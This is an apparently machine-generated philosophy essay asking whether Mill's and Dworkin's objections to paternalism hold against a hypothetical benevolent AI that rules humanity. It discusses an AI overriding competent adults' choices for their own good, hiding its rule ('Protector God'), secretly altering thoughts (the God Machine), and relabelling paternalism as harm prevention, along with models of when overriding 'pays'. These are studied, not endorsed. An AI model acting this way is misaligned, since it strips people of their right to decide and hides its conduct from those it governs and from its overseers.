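# Liberal anti-paternalism and benevolent AI rule over humanity

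## What paternalism is, and the case of a benevolent AI ruler

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, because someone thinks it is good for them. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the riders. A doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis to spare the patient distress is also acting paternalistically. Liberal political philosophers, who give individual freedom special weight, have objected to paternalism toward competent adults since at least the nineteenth century, but they had human rulers in mind. An artificial intelligence might one day know better than people do what is good for them. If such a system governed humanity benevolently and overrode people's choices for their own good, the old objections might not apply, because several of them depend on the ignorance or bad faith of the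 people in charge.

### Mill's harm principle

Discussions of paternalism usually start with the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may use power over a competent adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Other people may reason or plead with a man who is about to do something foolish, but they may not force him. Mill counted the pressure of public opinion as a kind of force, so the rule applies to neighbours as well as governments.

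In his early 1970s essay *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out that Mill's "very simple" principle combines two principles. The first, which almost nobody disputes, is that preventing harm to others can be a good enough reason for compulsion. The second is that a person's own good is never a good enough reason, and the argument over paternalism concerns only this claim.

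Mill meant the rule for people "in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children. He also excluded societies he regarded as backward, and accepted despotism over them if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. For everyone else, the rule protects what Mill called self-regarding conduct, meaning choices whose direct effects fall on the chooser, or on others only with their free and informed consent. His reasons were partly factual, chiefly that people usually know their own interests best, and partly about the value of choosing one's own life.

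### Dworkin's three conditions

Mill did not define paternalism. Dworkin later did, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. On this analysis X acts paternalistically towards Y, by doing or omitting Z, when three things are true:

1. Z limits Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented.
3. X's only reason is a belief that Z will make Y better off, or will serve Y's interests, values or good.

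Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to define. Suppose a father doesn't trust one child to manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in that child's interest. He acts for the child's good and without the child's agreement. But the child had no legal claim to the money, so seems to have lost no liberty.

Acting without someone's consent is also different from acting against their will. A patient whose doctor hides a diagnosis has not refused anything, because the patient does not know there is anything to refuse. The doctor still meets the condition of acting without consent, and so would an AI that ruled people without their noticing.

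Whether a law is paternalistic depends partly on the reason for it. Dworkin's essay gives the example of a helmet law that the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld because injured riders might end up living at public expense. Dworkin thought this reasoning dubious, but it concerns other people, so on the court's reasoning the law is not paternalistic, even though it takes away exactly the same freedom as a law meant to protect riders.

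A ruler that meets these conditions is acting paternalistically even if it is always right about what would benefit Y. The conditions also don't settle whether the act is wrong. Dworkin prefers a definition without moral judgments where possible, so that two people can agree that a policy is paternalistic and still disagree about whether to have it.

### Soft and hard, weak and strong, pure and impure

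The most important distinction for what follows comes from a case in the last chapter of Mill's *On Liberty*. An official sees someone start across a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty means doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. In Dworkin's version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a warning would be useless because the man speaks only Japanese.

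Soft paternalism is the view that interfering with someone for their own good is justified only when their choice is involuntary or uninformed, or to find out whether it is. A soft paternalist would hold the walker until it was clear that he understood the state of the bridge. If he understood and still wanted to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist would have to let go. Hard paternalism is the view that others may sometimes override even a voluntary, informed choice for the chooser's good, so a hard paternalist might keep hold of him.

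Economists often use "hard" and "soft" paternalism differently from philosophers. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, takes soft paternalism to mean government policies that change behaviour without changing people's options, such as default rules and campaigns to alter beliefs. *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, a 2013 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, places hard and soft on a single scale according to how large a burden the policy puts on the chooser, with prison near one end and a trivial fine or a vivid warning near the other. The same act can therefore be hard in one sense and soft in the other. Dragging the walker off the bridge is about as hard as an intervention gets on the economists' scale, but a philosophical soft paternalist would approve of it. Much of what economists have in mind would be more clearly called steering, which means changing how options appear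 so that people are more likely to choose one, without removing any. The philosophers' sense is the useful one for judging an AI that overrides people, because it separates the person who does not know the risk from the person who knows it and accepts it.

Weak and strong paternalism differ over what kind of mistake permits interference. A weak paternalist will correct a person's means but not their ends. If a driver prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist can make the driver wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist will also overrule ends, and so would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she sincerely prefers the wind in her hair to a lower risk of injury. Whether the choice was voluntary is a separate question. In his early essay, Dworkin admitted that he neglected to fasten his own seat belt, even though he weighed the inconvenience much as other people did, because he simply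 ignored the result. A weak paternalist could make him buckle up, since he was defeating his own purposes. A soft paternalist could do so only by arguing that such a lapse makes the choice less than voluntary.

The line between means and ends is not firm. Dworkin also imagined a man who knows the accident statistics but insists that the bother of wearing a seat belt outweighs them. The man seems to differ only in his values, which a weak paternalist must leave alone, but Dworkin argued that if he were badly hurt, he would look back and concede that the bother had not been so great, and in that sense he had misjudged a consequence. *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* raises the same difficulty. If a person's end is described as "for life to go well", every interference corrects means, but if it is described as smoking this cigarette right now, nearly every interference overrules an end.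 A very capable AI could therefore nearly always find some description under which it was only helping people get what they wanted.

Pure paternalism restricts only the people it protects, as when a rule keeps swimmers out of the water because no lifeguard is on duty. Impure paternalism also restricts others, as when a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Dworkin thought it would be mistaken and, in practice, hypocritical to treat such a ban as an ordinary case of preventing harm to others. Cigarettes harm only people who choose to smoke them, whereas a factory's neighbours cannot avoid its smoke. He suggested that impure paternalism may need a stronger defence than pure paternalism, because manufacturers lose some freedom for a restriction that is not for their own good.

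### An AI that knows better

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including two in which a benevolent AI rules. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people think this is good. In "Protector God", a nearly all-knowing AI promotes human happiness while preserving people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

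Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to humans according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, likens this to parents who provide for their children and decide when to reward or punish them, and rejects it as close to benevolent dictatorship. AI assistants already raise a smaller version of the problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when, if ever, an assistant may resist what a user says they want for the sake of the user's longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

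The case of the benevolent AI ruler rests on three assumptions, each of which shuts off an easy answer.

The case assumes that the AI knows people's interests better than they do. Without this assumption, it would be enough to reply that the AI is probably wrong. Glaeser makes that reply to human governments with a simple model. Suppose everyone is alike, and the only question is whether smoking is worth its true cost. Let *g* be the probability that the government knows that cost and *p* the probability that individuals know it. Letting the government decide raises welfare if and only if *g* > *p*. Glaeser expects *p* to be larger because individuals have more at stake in decisions about their own lives, misleading a few officials is cheaper than misleading millions of consumers, and a voter loses almost nothing by being mistaken. In the AI's case, *g* is larger than *p* by assumption.

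The political scientist Robert Dahl made a related objection to "guardianship", meaning rule by a class of people with superior knowledge. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), Dahl thought it practically impossible for guardians to have the knowledge and virtue required, and could find no group that had shown the necessary competence. A superintelligent system might appear to meet the knowledge requirement. Anyone who still objects then has to say whether the case against guardians was only about human limits or about something in the nature of government.

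The AI also aims at people's good, rather than serving its makers, a faction or itself. If it served any of those, the ordinary case against tyranny would be enough to reject it, without a theory of paternalism. The assumption that it is benevolent is a problem even for moderate views. Dworkin accepted some paternalistic laws, but only if the authorities prove how serious and how likely the harm is, and use the least restrictive method available, even at great expense. He justified these limits by the "ignorance, ill-will and stupidity" to be found among lawmakers. A ruler with none of these faults might still have to respect the same limits, but they would need a different justification.

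Finally, the AI has the power to override people by preventing or reversing their choices. An AI that could only inform and persuade would be an adviser, and the harm principle permits advice.

Imagining such a system is useful even if it is unlikely to exist. It helps separate objections to ignorant or self-serving rulers, which disappear under these assumptions, from objections to ruling competent adults for their own good, which remain however well it is done. Real arguments tend to mix the two. *All Watched Over* credits the long success of the United States to checks and balances, since its presidents were not all saints or geniuses, which is mostly a point about fallible rulers. The essay also calls for people to be free to pursue happiness as they themselves define it, which someone could support even under a ruler that never erred.

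The knowledge assumption does not fully settle whether overriding a person's choice benefits her. If her good consists of health, income and long life, this is a question of fact, and the AI by assumption knows the answer. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some people count being respected as an independent agent, or having the right to decide, as part of a person's good. On that view, each override is in one respect bad for the person it is meant to help, and how much this matters is partly a moral question, which better forecasting would not answer.

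### The sailor

Suppose a woman plans to cross an ocean alone in a small boat. She is a competent adult in a calm frame of mind. The AI correctly forecasts a 5% chance that she will die on the way. About five of every hundred sailors with her skill, boat and season would die, but the AI does not know whether she would be one of them. If it stopped all hundred, it would save about five lives and prevent about 95 people from making a crossing they would have survived.

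The AI can inform her by giving her the figure and the reasons behind it, and by arguing with her if she will listen. It can steer her, for instance by having her planning software show a safer route first while keeping every other route available. Or it can stop her by disabling the boat or bringing it back after she has left, which is the only one of the three that overrides her choice.

If the sailor has not heard the forecast, a soft paternalist would let the AI hold the boat long enough to tell her. If she understands the forecast and still wants to go, only a hard paternalist would keep her in port. Whether a weak paternalist would stop her depends on her aim. If she only needs to reach the other side, there are safer ways to get there, and forbidding this one serves her own purpose. If she wants to sail across alone, stopping her means judging that her aim is not worth a one-in-twenty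 chance of death, which takes a strong paternalist. Disabling her boat would be pure paternalism, while forbidding the boatyard to sell her one would be impure.

After describing the official who seizes the walker at the bridge, Mill added that where there is only a danger of harm and no certainty, others should warn the person and not forcibly prevent him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. A five per cent risk is a danger in this sense, so under Mill's rule the AI should warn her and then let her cross. His reason was that only the person taking the risk can judge whether the motive is good enough. That reason does not apply to the assumed AI, which knows her interests better than she does, and so presumably also knows better what the crossing is worth to her.

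Dworkin had a different reason for leaving people like her alone, which was that a person is entitled to take some risks, even very great ones. He compared seat belts with mountain-climbing. A seat-belt law is a trivial restriction on driving, but a ban on climbing removes an activity that may be central to someone's identity. The sailor is more like the climber. The kind of AI assumed here would already have considered how much sailing means to her, and it might still conclude that she would be better off ashore. Whether she may go anyway depends on whether she has the right to decide even when the AI is the better judge.

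## Which AI interventions are paternalism, and which prevent harm to others or solve coordination problems

Much of what a benevolent AI ruler would do for humanity would not be paternalistic. If it stopped someone from releasing an engineered virus, it would be protecting the people the virus would kill, which Mill's harm principle permits. If it enforced a limit on working hours that workers wanted but could not keep to individually, it would be carrying out their judgement instead of replacing it. Objections to paternalism apply only to the remaining interventions, so a ruler who dislikes those objections has an incentive to understate how many of its interventions are paternalistic.

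### A sorting test

Dworkin's definition counts an act as paternalistic only if the person's own good is the sole reason for it, but real policies usually have several reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a legislature that passes a rule for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been sufficient. The motive is paternalistic, but people subject to the rule cannot object that it has no other justification. What an AI may do depends more on the available justification than on the motive, so the test below is about justification. The test is meant for competent adults, since children and people in crisis raise separate questions.

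1. Name the people whose interests are supposed to justify the intervention.
2. Find out whether those people consented. If the AI is protecting the same person it restrains, this means asking whether she agreed to the restraint. If it is protecting other people, it means asking whether they freely accepted the risk, knowing what it was.
3. Strike out every reason that involves overruling someone about their own good, and see whether the remaining reasons are enough.

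An intervention depends on paternalism if preventing harm to others and solving coordination problems are not enough to justify it. Ulysses's crew did not treat him paternalistically by keeping him tied to the mast, because he had ordered them to do so in order to hear the Sirens and survive. Banning the sale of a drug to someone who knows and accepts its risks is impure paternalism, like banning cigarettes, because it restricts sellers to protect buyers.

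Striking out reasons is useful because interventions often have harmless extra reasons. The man with the virus might well die of it himself, and saving him might be one of the AI's reasons for stopping him. The case for stopping him is just as strong without that reason.

Some bans are not meant to protect anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dwarf tossing, a bar-room contest whose participants are paid and wear helmets. Some people would ban it because they think it is wrong in itself, whether or not it hurts anyone or corrupts those who take part. Philosophers call this view legal moralism. Such a ban is not paternalistic, but the harm principle rules out both legal moralism and paternalism.

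| Intervention | Whose interests justify it | Did they consent? | Enough reason without overruling anyone about their own good? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the sailor | The sailor's | She refuses the restraint | No | Paternalism |
| Blocking a pandemic weapon | Everyone it might infect | They never accepted the risk | Yes | Harm prevention |
| Preventing a war of conquest | The people under attack | They never accepted the risk | Yes | Harm prevention |
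| Keeping drink from someone who turns violent when drunk | Likely victims | They never accepted the risk | Yes | Harm prevention |
| Compulsory vaccination | The recipient, and people she might infect | She refuses, and they have not accepted the risk | Only if the vaccine prevents enough transmission | Depends on the vaccine |
| Banning a recreational drug | Its users | They accept the risk | Only if users often harm others | Usually impure paternalism |
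| Capping working hours | The workers | Most want a cap that binds everyone | Yes, for workers who want the cap | Coordination, except for dissenters |
| Enforcing an arms treaty | People in the states that signed | Their governments agreed | Yes | Coordination |

Whether compulsory vaccination is purely paternalistic depends on whether the vaccine prevents transmission. A tetanus vaccine protects only the person who receives it, so an AI's only reason to compel her to take it would be her own good. If a vaccine also stops her from infecting others, the AI has a second reason, which is to prevent harm to them.

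The row about drink comes from Mill, who thought ordinary drunkenness was no business of the law. But if a court had convicted a man of violence while drunk, Mill would have allowed a special restriction on that man alone, with a penalty if he were found drunk again. Mill objected much more strongly to general prohibition. Its supporters said they were regulating sellers, and that selling is a social act, but Mill replied that the real loss of liberty fell on the buyer, since the state "might just as well forbid him to drink wine".

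An intervention that prevents harm to others may still be wrong. Someone who wins a competitive examination wins at the other candidates' expense, but Mill thought society should intervene only against fraud, treachery or force. Szerletics points out in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* that harm to others seems to be necessary but not sufficient to justify coercion in Mill's scheme. An AI that could spare the losing candidates their disappointment would therefore still need a further reason to intervene.

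### Rules that people want but cannot keep alone

Mill used factory hours to explain coordination in *Principles of Political Economy*. Suppose that cutting the working day from ten hours to nine would leave wages about the same, and that the workers all know this. They still might not get the shorter day, because each worker has a reason to stay late whatever the others do. A worker who left after nine hours while others stayed for ten would lose a tenth of his pay, or his job. If nearly everyone else left after nine, a worker who stayed would earn what they did plus another hour's wages. A law could help the workers get the shorter day. In a passage that Dworkin quotes in his early essay, Mill wrote that such laws do not overrule people's judgment of their own interest but "give effect to that judgment".

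The argument is easier to check with numbers. Each worker chooses between resting in the evening and working overtime, and the figures measure how well off she is.

| | Everyone else rests | Everyone else works overtime |
|---|---|---|
| She rests | 6 | 0 |
| She works overtime | 7 | 2 |

Overtime gets her 7 instead of 6 if the others rest, and 2 instead of 0 if they work overtime too. She and everyone else do better with overtime either way, so they all end up with 2 when they could all have had 6. A promise to rest would not be enough, because each of them could gain 1 by breaking it. A rule that bound only her would leave her with 0, so she wants one that binds the others as well. She gives up very little to get it, because she could only have had the 7 if everyone else rested, which they had no reason to do.

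A mild penalty can enforce the rule. A fine above 1 is enough to keep a worker resting when the others rest, and a fine above 2 makes resting the better choice whatever the others do.

This justification does not depend on the AI knowing more than the workers, who can read the table for themselves. The AI assures each worker that the others will comply, as a trade union or a labour inspectorate might. Arms treaties often have the same structure. Two governments may both prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race and still build weapons because neither can be sure what the other is doing. An AI that could detect hidden weapons and stop their production would give both governments something they had asked for. This justification would not apply to a government that never signed, so the AI would have to show that the government's weapons endangered other people.

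Mill noticed how easily people confuse rules that solve coordination problems with paternalism. Under a colonisation scheme associated with Edward Gibbon Wakefield, the authorities would set a high price on land, so that new arrivals had to work for wages for some years before buying a farm. Critics complained that legislators were claiming to know the settlers' interests better than the settlers did. Mill called this a complete misunderstanding, because each settler would benefit if all of them waited, but none would benefit from waiting alone. That defence works only if the settlers agreed that they would be better off if everyone waited. The scheme did not carry out the judgement of a labourer who would rather have had fifty acres at once, even in a colony with nobody to hire. A ruler can abuse the idea of coordination by announcing what everyone would agree to without finding out whether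 they do.

The working-hours rule has the same weakness. Suppose one worker enjoys her job, needs the money, and values the all-overtime outcome at 5 and the all-rest outcome at 3. The rule leaves her 2 worse off, so it cannot be carrying out her own judgement. If the AI includes her because it thinks she ought to rest, that is paternalism. If it includes her because her overtime would drive her colleagues back to overtime, it is restraining her for their sake. Mill accepted the second kind of reason for a weekly day of rest, since people who work on Sunday may force others to work too. He refused to extend it to leisure activities, such as visiting a museum, because one person's choice of leisure doesn't force others to do the same.

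The number of dissenters affects whether their colleagues' interests are enough to justify binding them. Suppose the value of resting falls linearly from 6, when everyone else rests, to 0, when nobody else does. If 5% of workers are exempt, the rest get 5.7 each, which is hardly a loss, and they remain better off than with no rule until two-thirds of the workforce is exempt. Human lawmakers often refuse exemptions because they cannot tell a worker who truly prefers overtime from one who would like everybody else to rest while she gets 7. The assumed AI can tell them apart, so it lacks one of the better excuses for binding people who never wanted the rule. Better knowledge may not settle who has the authority to impose the rule on the remaining dissenters.

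### Blocking only grave wrongs

Some philosophers have imagined an AI ruler that would only prevent serious harm to others. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend their thought experiment of the God Machine, a computer that monitors every human mind and can alter a thought within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It does not intervene in petty theft or tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference as bad in itself and think it is justified only when it prevents something worse.

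By the sorting test, preventing murders is not paternalism, because each intervention is justified by the victims' interests and the victims have not consented to being murdered. A machine with the same powers could be paternalistic if it blocked a murder to save the murderer's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that moral paternalism, and anyone who thinks, as Plato did, that wrongdoing damages the wrongdoer's soul could give this reason for intervening.

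The bioethicist John Harris is the best-known critic of the idea. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he had already objected to proposals to make people morally better by compulsory biological means. He drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argued that if people cannot choose wrong, doing right is no longer a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must."

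Persson and Savulescu answer with an argument based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. In it, a woman has a device in her brain that would stop her from deciding to do wrong. She considers the reasons and decides to do right, so the device never switches on. She decided exactly as she would have without it, so it is hard to see why she deserves less credit than someone who has no device. They also say that a person who happily stays in a room, not knowing that the door is locked, stays freely even though he could not have left.

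Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people lose something when they lose an option, even one they never use. Suppose officials secretly cancel your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out, but you were not free to go. Or suppose a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her suffering becomes unbearable, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills. She dies naturally without trying to take them. Harris thinks it absurd to say she lost nothing.

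I would separate these replies, because they support different conclusions.

The passport example shows that an unused freedom can matter. Intervening in the painkiller case would be paternalism, since the machine would be protecting the woman from her own decision. Persson and Savulescu's list of permanently forbidden acts covers killing innocent people without their consent, so it would not cover her act.

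The objection about virtue also depends on how the machine works. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* distinguishes freedom of action from freedom of choice, and finds Harris unclear about which he is defending. An AI that jammed the murderer's gun would protect the victim as well as one that rewrote the murderer's thoughts, and it would leave him free to choose evil. If both methods are available, the harm principle gives the AI no reason to alter his thoughts.

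Persson and Savulescu accept that their machine takes away more freedom than a law does, since a person can break a law and take the punishment. They think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies this loss, and in *Enharrisment*, a later reply to Harris, they say that freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being. This claim is broader than their case requires. The machine stays within the harm principle if only the well-being of victims counts, but if the well-being of the person under restraint counts too, the same balancing could justify stopping the sailor.

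Keeping the machine to its list is a further problem. Harris suggests that a machine able to think for itself might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for future children to have neither. Persson and Savulescu propose that an elected assembly review borderline acts, while some acts stay permanently forbidden and others permanently allowed. If the assembly were about to move an act off either permanent list, the machine would interfere with that decision too. Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that people under such a machine are unfree even when it leaves them alone, because the same techniques could control anything they do. This objection is to the power itself, so it would apply even to a machine that had never made a paternalistic decision.

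### When better prediction finds harm everywhere

Persson and Savulescu gave the God Machine a short list, but an AI that applied the harm principle without a list might find that almost no conduct was self-regarding. The sailor's death would grieve her parents, deprive her employer of a good engineer, and perhaps prevent her from meeting a stranger in ten years who would have been happier for it. Even a late night slightly raises the chance of a road accident the next morning. Mill's contemporary James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Szerletics quotes, objected that the most important part of our conduct "regards both ourselves and others". Human officials have the excuse of not knowing most of these effects, but the assumed AI could list them and give their probabilities.

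In chapter IV of *On Liberty*, Mill admits that what people do to themselves can seriously affect those close to them and, to a smaller degree, society at large. He argues that an act is no longer protected when it causes "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. But society should tolerate "merely contingent" or "constructive" injury for the sake of freedom. By this he means injury from an act that breaks no specific duty and causes no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except the agent. So nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman may be punished for being drunk on duty. A man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts may be punished for failing his creditors, and would have been just as guilty if he had put their money into a prudent investment.

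The division may not survive an AI that can trace distant effects. Suppose a surgeon wants to retire at fifty and paint, and the AI correctly forecasts that three people it can name, all now healthy, will die because she is not there to operate on them. Mill would have called this injury contingent, but it has become definite and has assignable victims. If "definite" means that someone can identify the damage and who will suffer it, then better prediction leaves less conduct protected, and a sufficiently good forecaster might leave none.

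Mill's examples suggest a more reliable way to draw the line, by what people owe one another. The debtor is guilty because he owed the money, not because of any forecast. The losing examination candidate suffers a loss that is certain and entirely traceable to the winner, but the winner owed him nothing. Mill also objected to punishing people for reducing their ability to provide benefits that society "does not pretend it has a right to exact", and this objection closely fits the surgeon's case. She may owe something to patients whose treatment she has begun, but the forecast does not show that she owes another fifteen years of work to people she has never met.

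This defence holds, but Mill cannot say that people owe strangers nothing, because he counted "selfish abstinence" from defending others against injury as a wrong. He gave no exact account of how much they owe. He also argued that society should tolerate constructive injury because freedom was worth more than the inconvenience. An AI could check that judgement case by case, and might find that forcing this particular surgeon to work would do more good than harm. Anyone who still wants to protect her needs a view about the limits of her duties that does not depend on the total good and harm. Mill's claim that bad examples do more good than harm, because they display their own painful consequences, is also a generalisation about human behaviour, and the AI may know of exceptions.

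Without such a limit, the harm principle becomes the doctrine Mill called monstrous. The secretary of a temperance alliance had claimed that the drink trade violated his "social rights" by creating disorder and surrounding him with moral dangers. Mill thought this amounted to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought, which would justify any violation of liberty. The secretary had to guess how much his neighbours' drinking harmed him. An AI could tell him in detail, but he would still have no right to their sobriety.

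Some of the expansion would be legitimate, though. People have a duty not to infect others with a deadly disease or drive when they are about to have a seizure, and they can break it simply because they do not know the danger. If an AI correctly predicts that a particular driver will black out this afternoon, keeping him off the road protects other people from a definite risk. Better prediction should change what people may do in such cases, because it identifies breaches of a duty that everyone already accepted.

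### Mixed motives and relabelling

A ruler that wanted to override people for their own good could therefore look for an effect on somebody else and cite that instead. Mill disliked this even more than open paternalism. He wrote that if society was going to punish adults for not taking care of themselves, he would rather it were "for their own sake" than under the pretence of protecting their usefulness to others. He also warned that almost any legitimate freedom could be represented, "and fairly too", as making some crime easier. Relabelling is therefore hard to catch, because the ruler need not lie.

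One way to detect paternalism presented as preventing harm to others is to prevent that harm by other means and see whether the restriction is lifted. In the Rhode Island helmet case, where the court's concern was public expense, suppose a rider buys insurance that covers every cost of an accident, including long-term care. If the state still requires the helmet, public expense was not its reason, or not its only one. Mill's proposals for poisons also addressed harm to others by less restrictive means. Because poisons have innocent uses, he would not ban them or require a doctor's certificate for every sale. He would have sellers label the bottle and record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would make a murderer easier to trace while leaving everyone else free to buy.

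Another check is to see how far the restriction goes. Mill thought that taxing alcohol only to make it harder to get was a milder form of prohibition. But because governments need revenue, he approved of taxing alcohol up to the point that raised the most money, provided the state needed all of it. Suppose that drinkers buy 100 bottles when there is no tax and 10 fewer for every pound of tax. With a tax of £5, they buy 50 bottles and the state raises £250. With a tax of £8, they buy only 20 and the state raises £160. The need for revenue can justify the first £5 but not the extra £3, which loses money. Unless drinkers are harming other people, the only purpose left for the extra £3 is to make them drink less for their own good.

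The tax also shows how a rule can pass a fair test and still have a paternalistic motive. Mill thought that a government choosing what to tax should prefer goods it considers harmful in more than moderate amounts. The need for revenue justifies having a tax, but the government puts it on drink because of a judgement about drinkers' welfare. This is a small concession when a government has only a few taxes. An AI that managed all of a society's taxes, licences and safety rules would make thousands of such choices. Each could have an adequate public reason, and together they could still push people a long way towards the life the AI preferred. Checking the rules one at a time would miss this, so someone would have to look for a pattern across them. They could check, for instance, whether the AI treated two activities with equal risks to third parties equally when it approved of only one of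 them.

The sailor's case is simpler. Suppose the AI says it is holding her boat to protect the lifeboat crews. One crossing in ten ends in a rescue, and one rescue in 500 kills a rescuer, so each crossing carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing someone else. The crews are volunteers who know the danger, which weakens the argument. She then offers to sail without a distress beacon and signs a statement that nobody is to come for her. Letting her go would show that the AI was protecting the crews, but if it still holds the boat, it must justify this by claiming to know better than she does what is good for her.

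## The argument that people know their own interests best

Mill argued that competent adults should choose for themselves because they know their own interests best. This epistemic argument looks like the weakest liberal objection to a benevolent AI ruler, since the scenario assumes that the AI knows people's interests better than they do.

### Mill's premises

Mill gives the argument in a few sentences of chapter IV of *On Liberty*. It has three premises:

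1. The most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.
2. She cares more than anyone else about how her life goes. Unless they are strongly attached to her, other people have only a "trifling" interest in it, and society's interest is "fractional, and altogether indirect".
3. When society overrules her, it has to rely on general presumptions. These may be false, and people who see her situation only from outside are as likely as not to misapply even the true ones.

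If people know their own interests best, then those who overrule someone about her own life will probably choose worse than she would have. Mill called this the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct. He thought others could advise her, but that she was the final judge.

The argument's premise that a person knows her own interests best is false if we assume an AI that knows them better, though only experiments can show how close real systems come to this. Even compared with other people, she has a greater advantage in knowing some facts than others. She knows what she is feeling now without having to infer it, whereas anyone else must work it out from what she says and does. But many important choices depend on how she will feel later, which she also has to predict. A sailor considering forty days alone at sea may never have spent that long alone, while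 the AI may have records of hundreds of people who have.

The sailor's stronger motive matters to the argument because it makes her careful. A tired official deciding a stranger's case may not read the whole file. The AI aims at her good and does not get tired, so having no personal stake would not make it careless. Mill also wrote that such decisions should rest with "those who are to abide the consequences", and she would have to live with the result. That is a reason to think the decision belongs to her, but it is not evidence that she will make it better.

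The premise about general presumptions works best against laws, which treat everyone alike. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, cite a study in which 29% of people were biased towards having money now and 37% were biased towards having it later. A policy that made everyone more patient would push the 37% further in the wrong direction. Rizzo and Whitman say that an omniscient planner would write a separate policy for each person, which no real government can do. The assumed AI could do this. It would still reason from frequencies, such as five deaths in every hundred crossings, but it would take account of everything known about this sailor.

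If the premises fail, Mill's absolute ban on paternalism may fail with them. Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, reads Mill as assigning each kind of decision to whoever is most competent to make it. Mill wanted local councils to run purely local business because central government lacked detailed knowledge of local people and things. He opposed intervention in the internal affairs of other civilised countries because an outside power had "no chance of properly understanding" them. If he protected individuals for the same reason, a ruler that understood them better than they understood themselves would have a claim to decide for them. Turner thinks Mill could have given up the absolute ban in light of modern psychology and kept his other main defence of liberty, that free discussion and experiment improve people. Dworkin argued more generally, in his early essay, that an argument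 from good consequences can establish a presumption against interference but not an absolute ban.

### The evidence from psychology

Critics challenged Mill's claim about self-knowledge well before anyone tested it against AI. In 2013 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has since made proposals for AI that steers people, reviewed Sarah Conly's book *Against Autonomy* in The New York Review of Books. He argued that behavioural research had weakened Mill's premise. People neglect the future, so they put off saving and seeing the doctor. They judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, so they may overestimate the danger of hurricanes just after one hits them. They are too optimistic about themselves. In one study more than 80% of drivers thought they were safer and more skilful than the median driver. Outsiders may therefore know the probabilities better than the person taking the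 risk.

These findings are about probability, delay and self-assessment. They do not show that anyone else knows better than a person herself whether she likes the sea, or that officials make fewer mistakes than the people they regulate. Sunstein accepted that officials may make the same errors, and he valued freedom of choice partly because it protects people from those errors.

Rizzo and Whitman were replying to a later article in which Sunstein argued that behavioural policymakers could overcome their lack of knowledge. They object that to correct a bias in a particular person, a planner would have to know how strong it is in her and what she already does about it, as well as that the bias exists in general. Someone who eats dessert only at weekends may look as if she keeps breaking her diet when she is following it exactly. Biases can also offset each other. A person who is too reluctant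 to work now for later rewards may still work hard because she overestimates the rewards, and correcting only her overconfidence would make her work too little. Outside control may also weaken self-control. In one study they cite, people who practised self-control for two weeks became better at it even in an unrelated area, and those who had started with the least gained the most. A ruler that controlled people's behaviour entirely for them would deprive them of this practice, and might then use their weakness to justify more control.

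Rizzo and Whitman accuse Sunstein of assuming the problem away by asking what policy should be if planners knew all these things. The benevolent AI ruler has this knowledge by stipulation, so most of their reply does not apply to that case. Whitman had already conceded, in *Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2010), that policymakers with all the relevant information could make people better off by their own standards.

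### When overriding pays

A simple model shows how much better the AI's judgement must be before overriding someone is worthwhile. She chooses rightly with probability *q*, and the AI does so with probability *p*. (In Glaeser's model *p* belonged to the individual.) A right choice is worth *B* to her and a wrong one is worth nothing. Taking the decision away from her costs *c*. If she decides, she can expect *qB*, and if the AI decides, she can expect *pB* − *c*. Overriding therefore pays only if

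(*p* − *q*)*B* > *c*.

Glaeser's rule, that the party more likely to know should decide, is the special case in which *c* is zero. The table uses *B* = 100 and *c* = 10.

| Situation | *q* | *p* | Value if she decides | Value if the AI decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is slightly better | 0.70 | 0.75 | 70 | 65 | Leave her alone |
| The AI is almost always right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 70 | 89 | Override her |
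| The AI tells her what it knows | 0.95 | 0.99 | 95 | 89 | Leave her alone |

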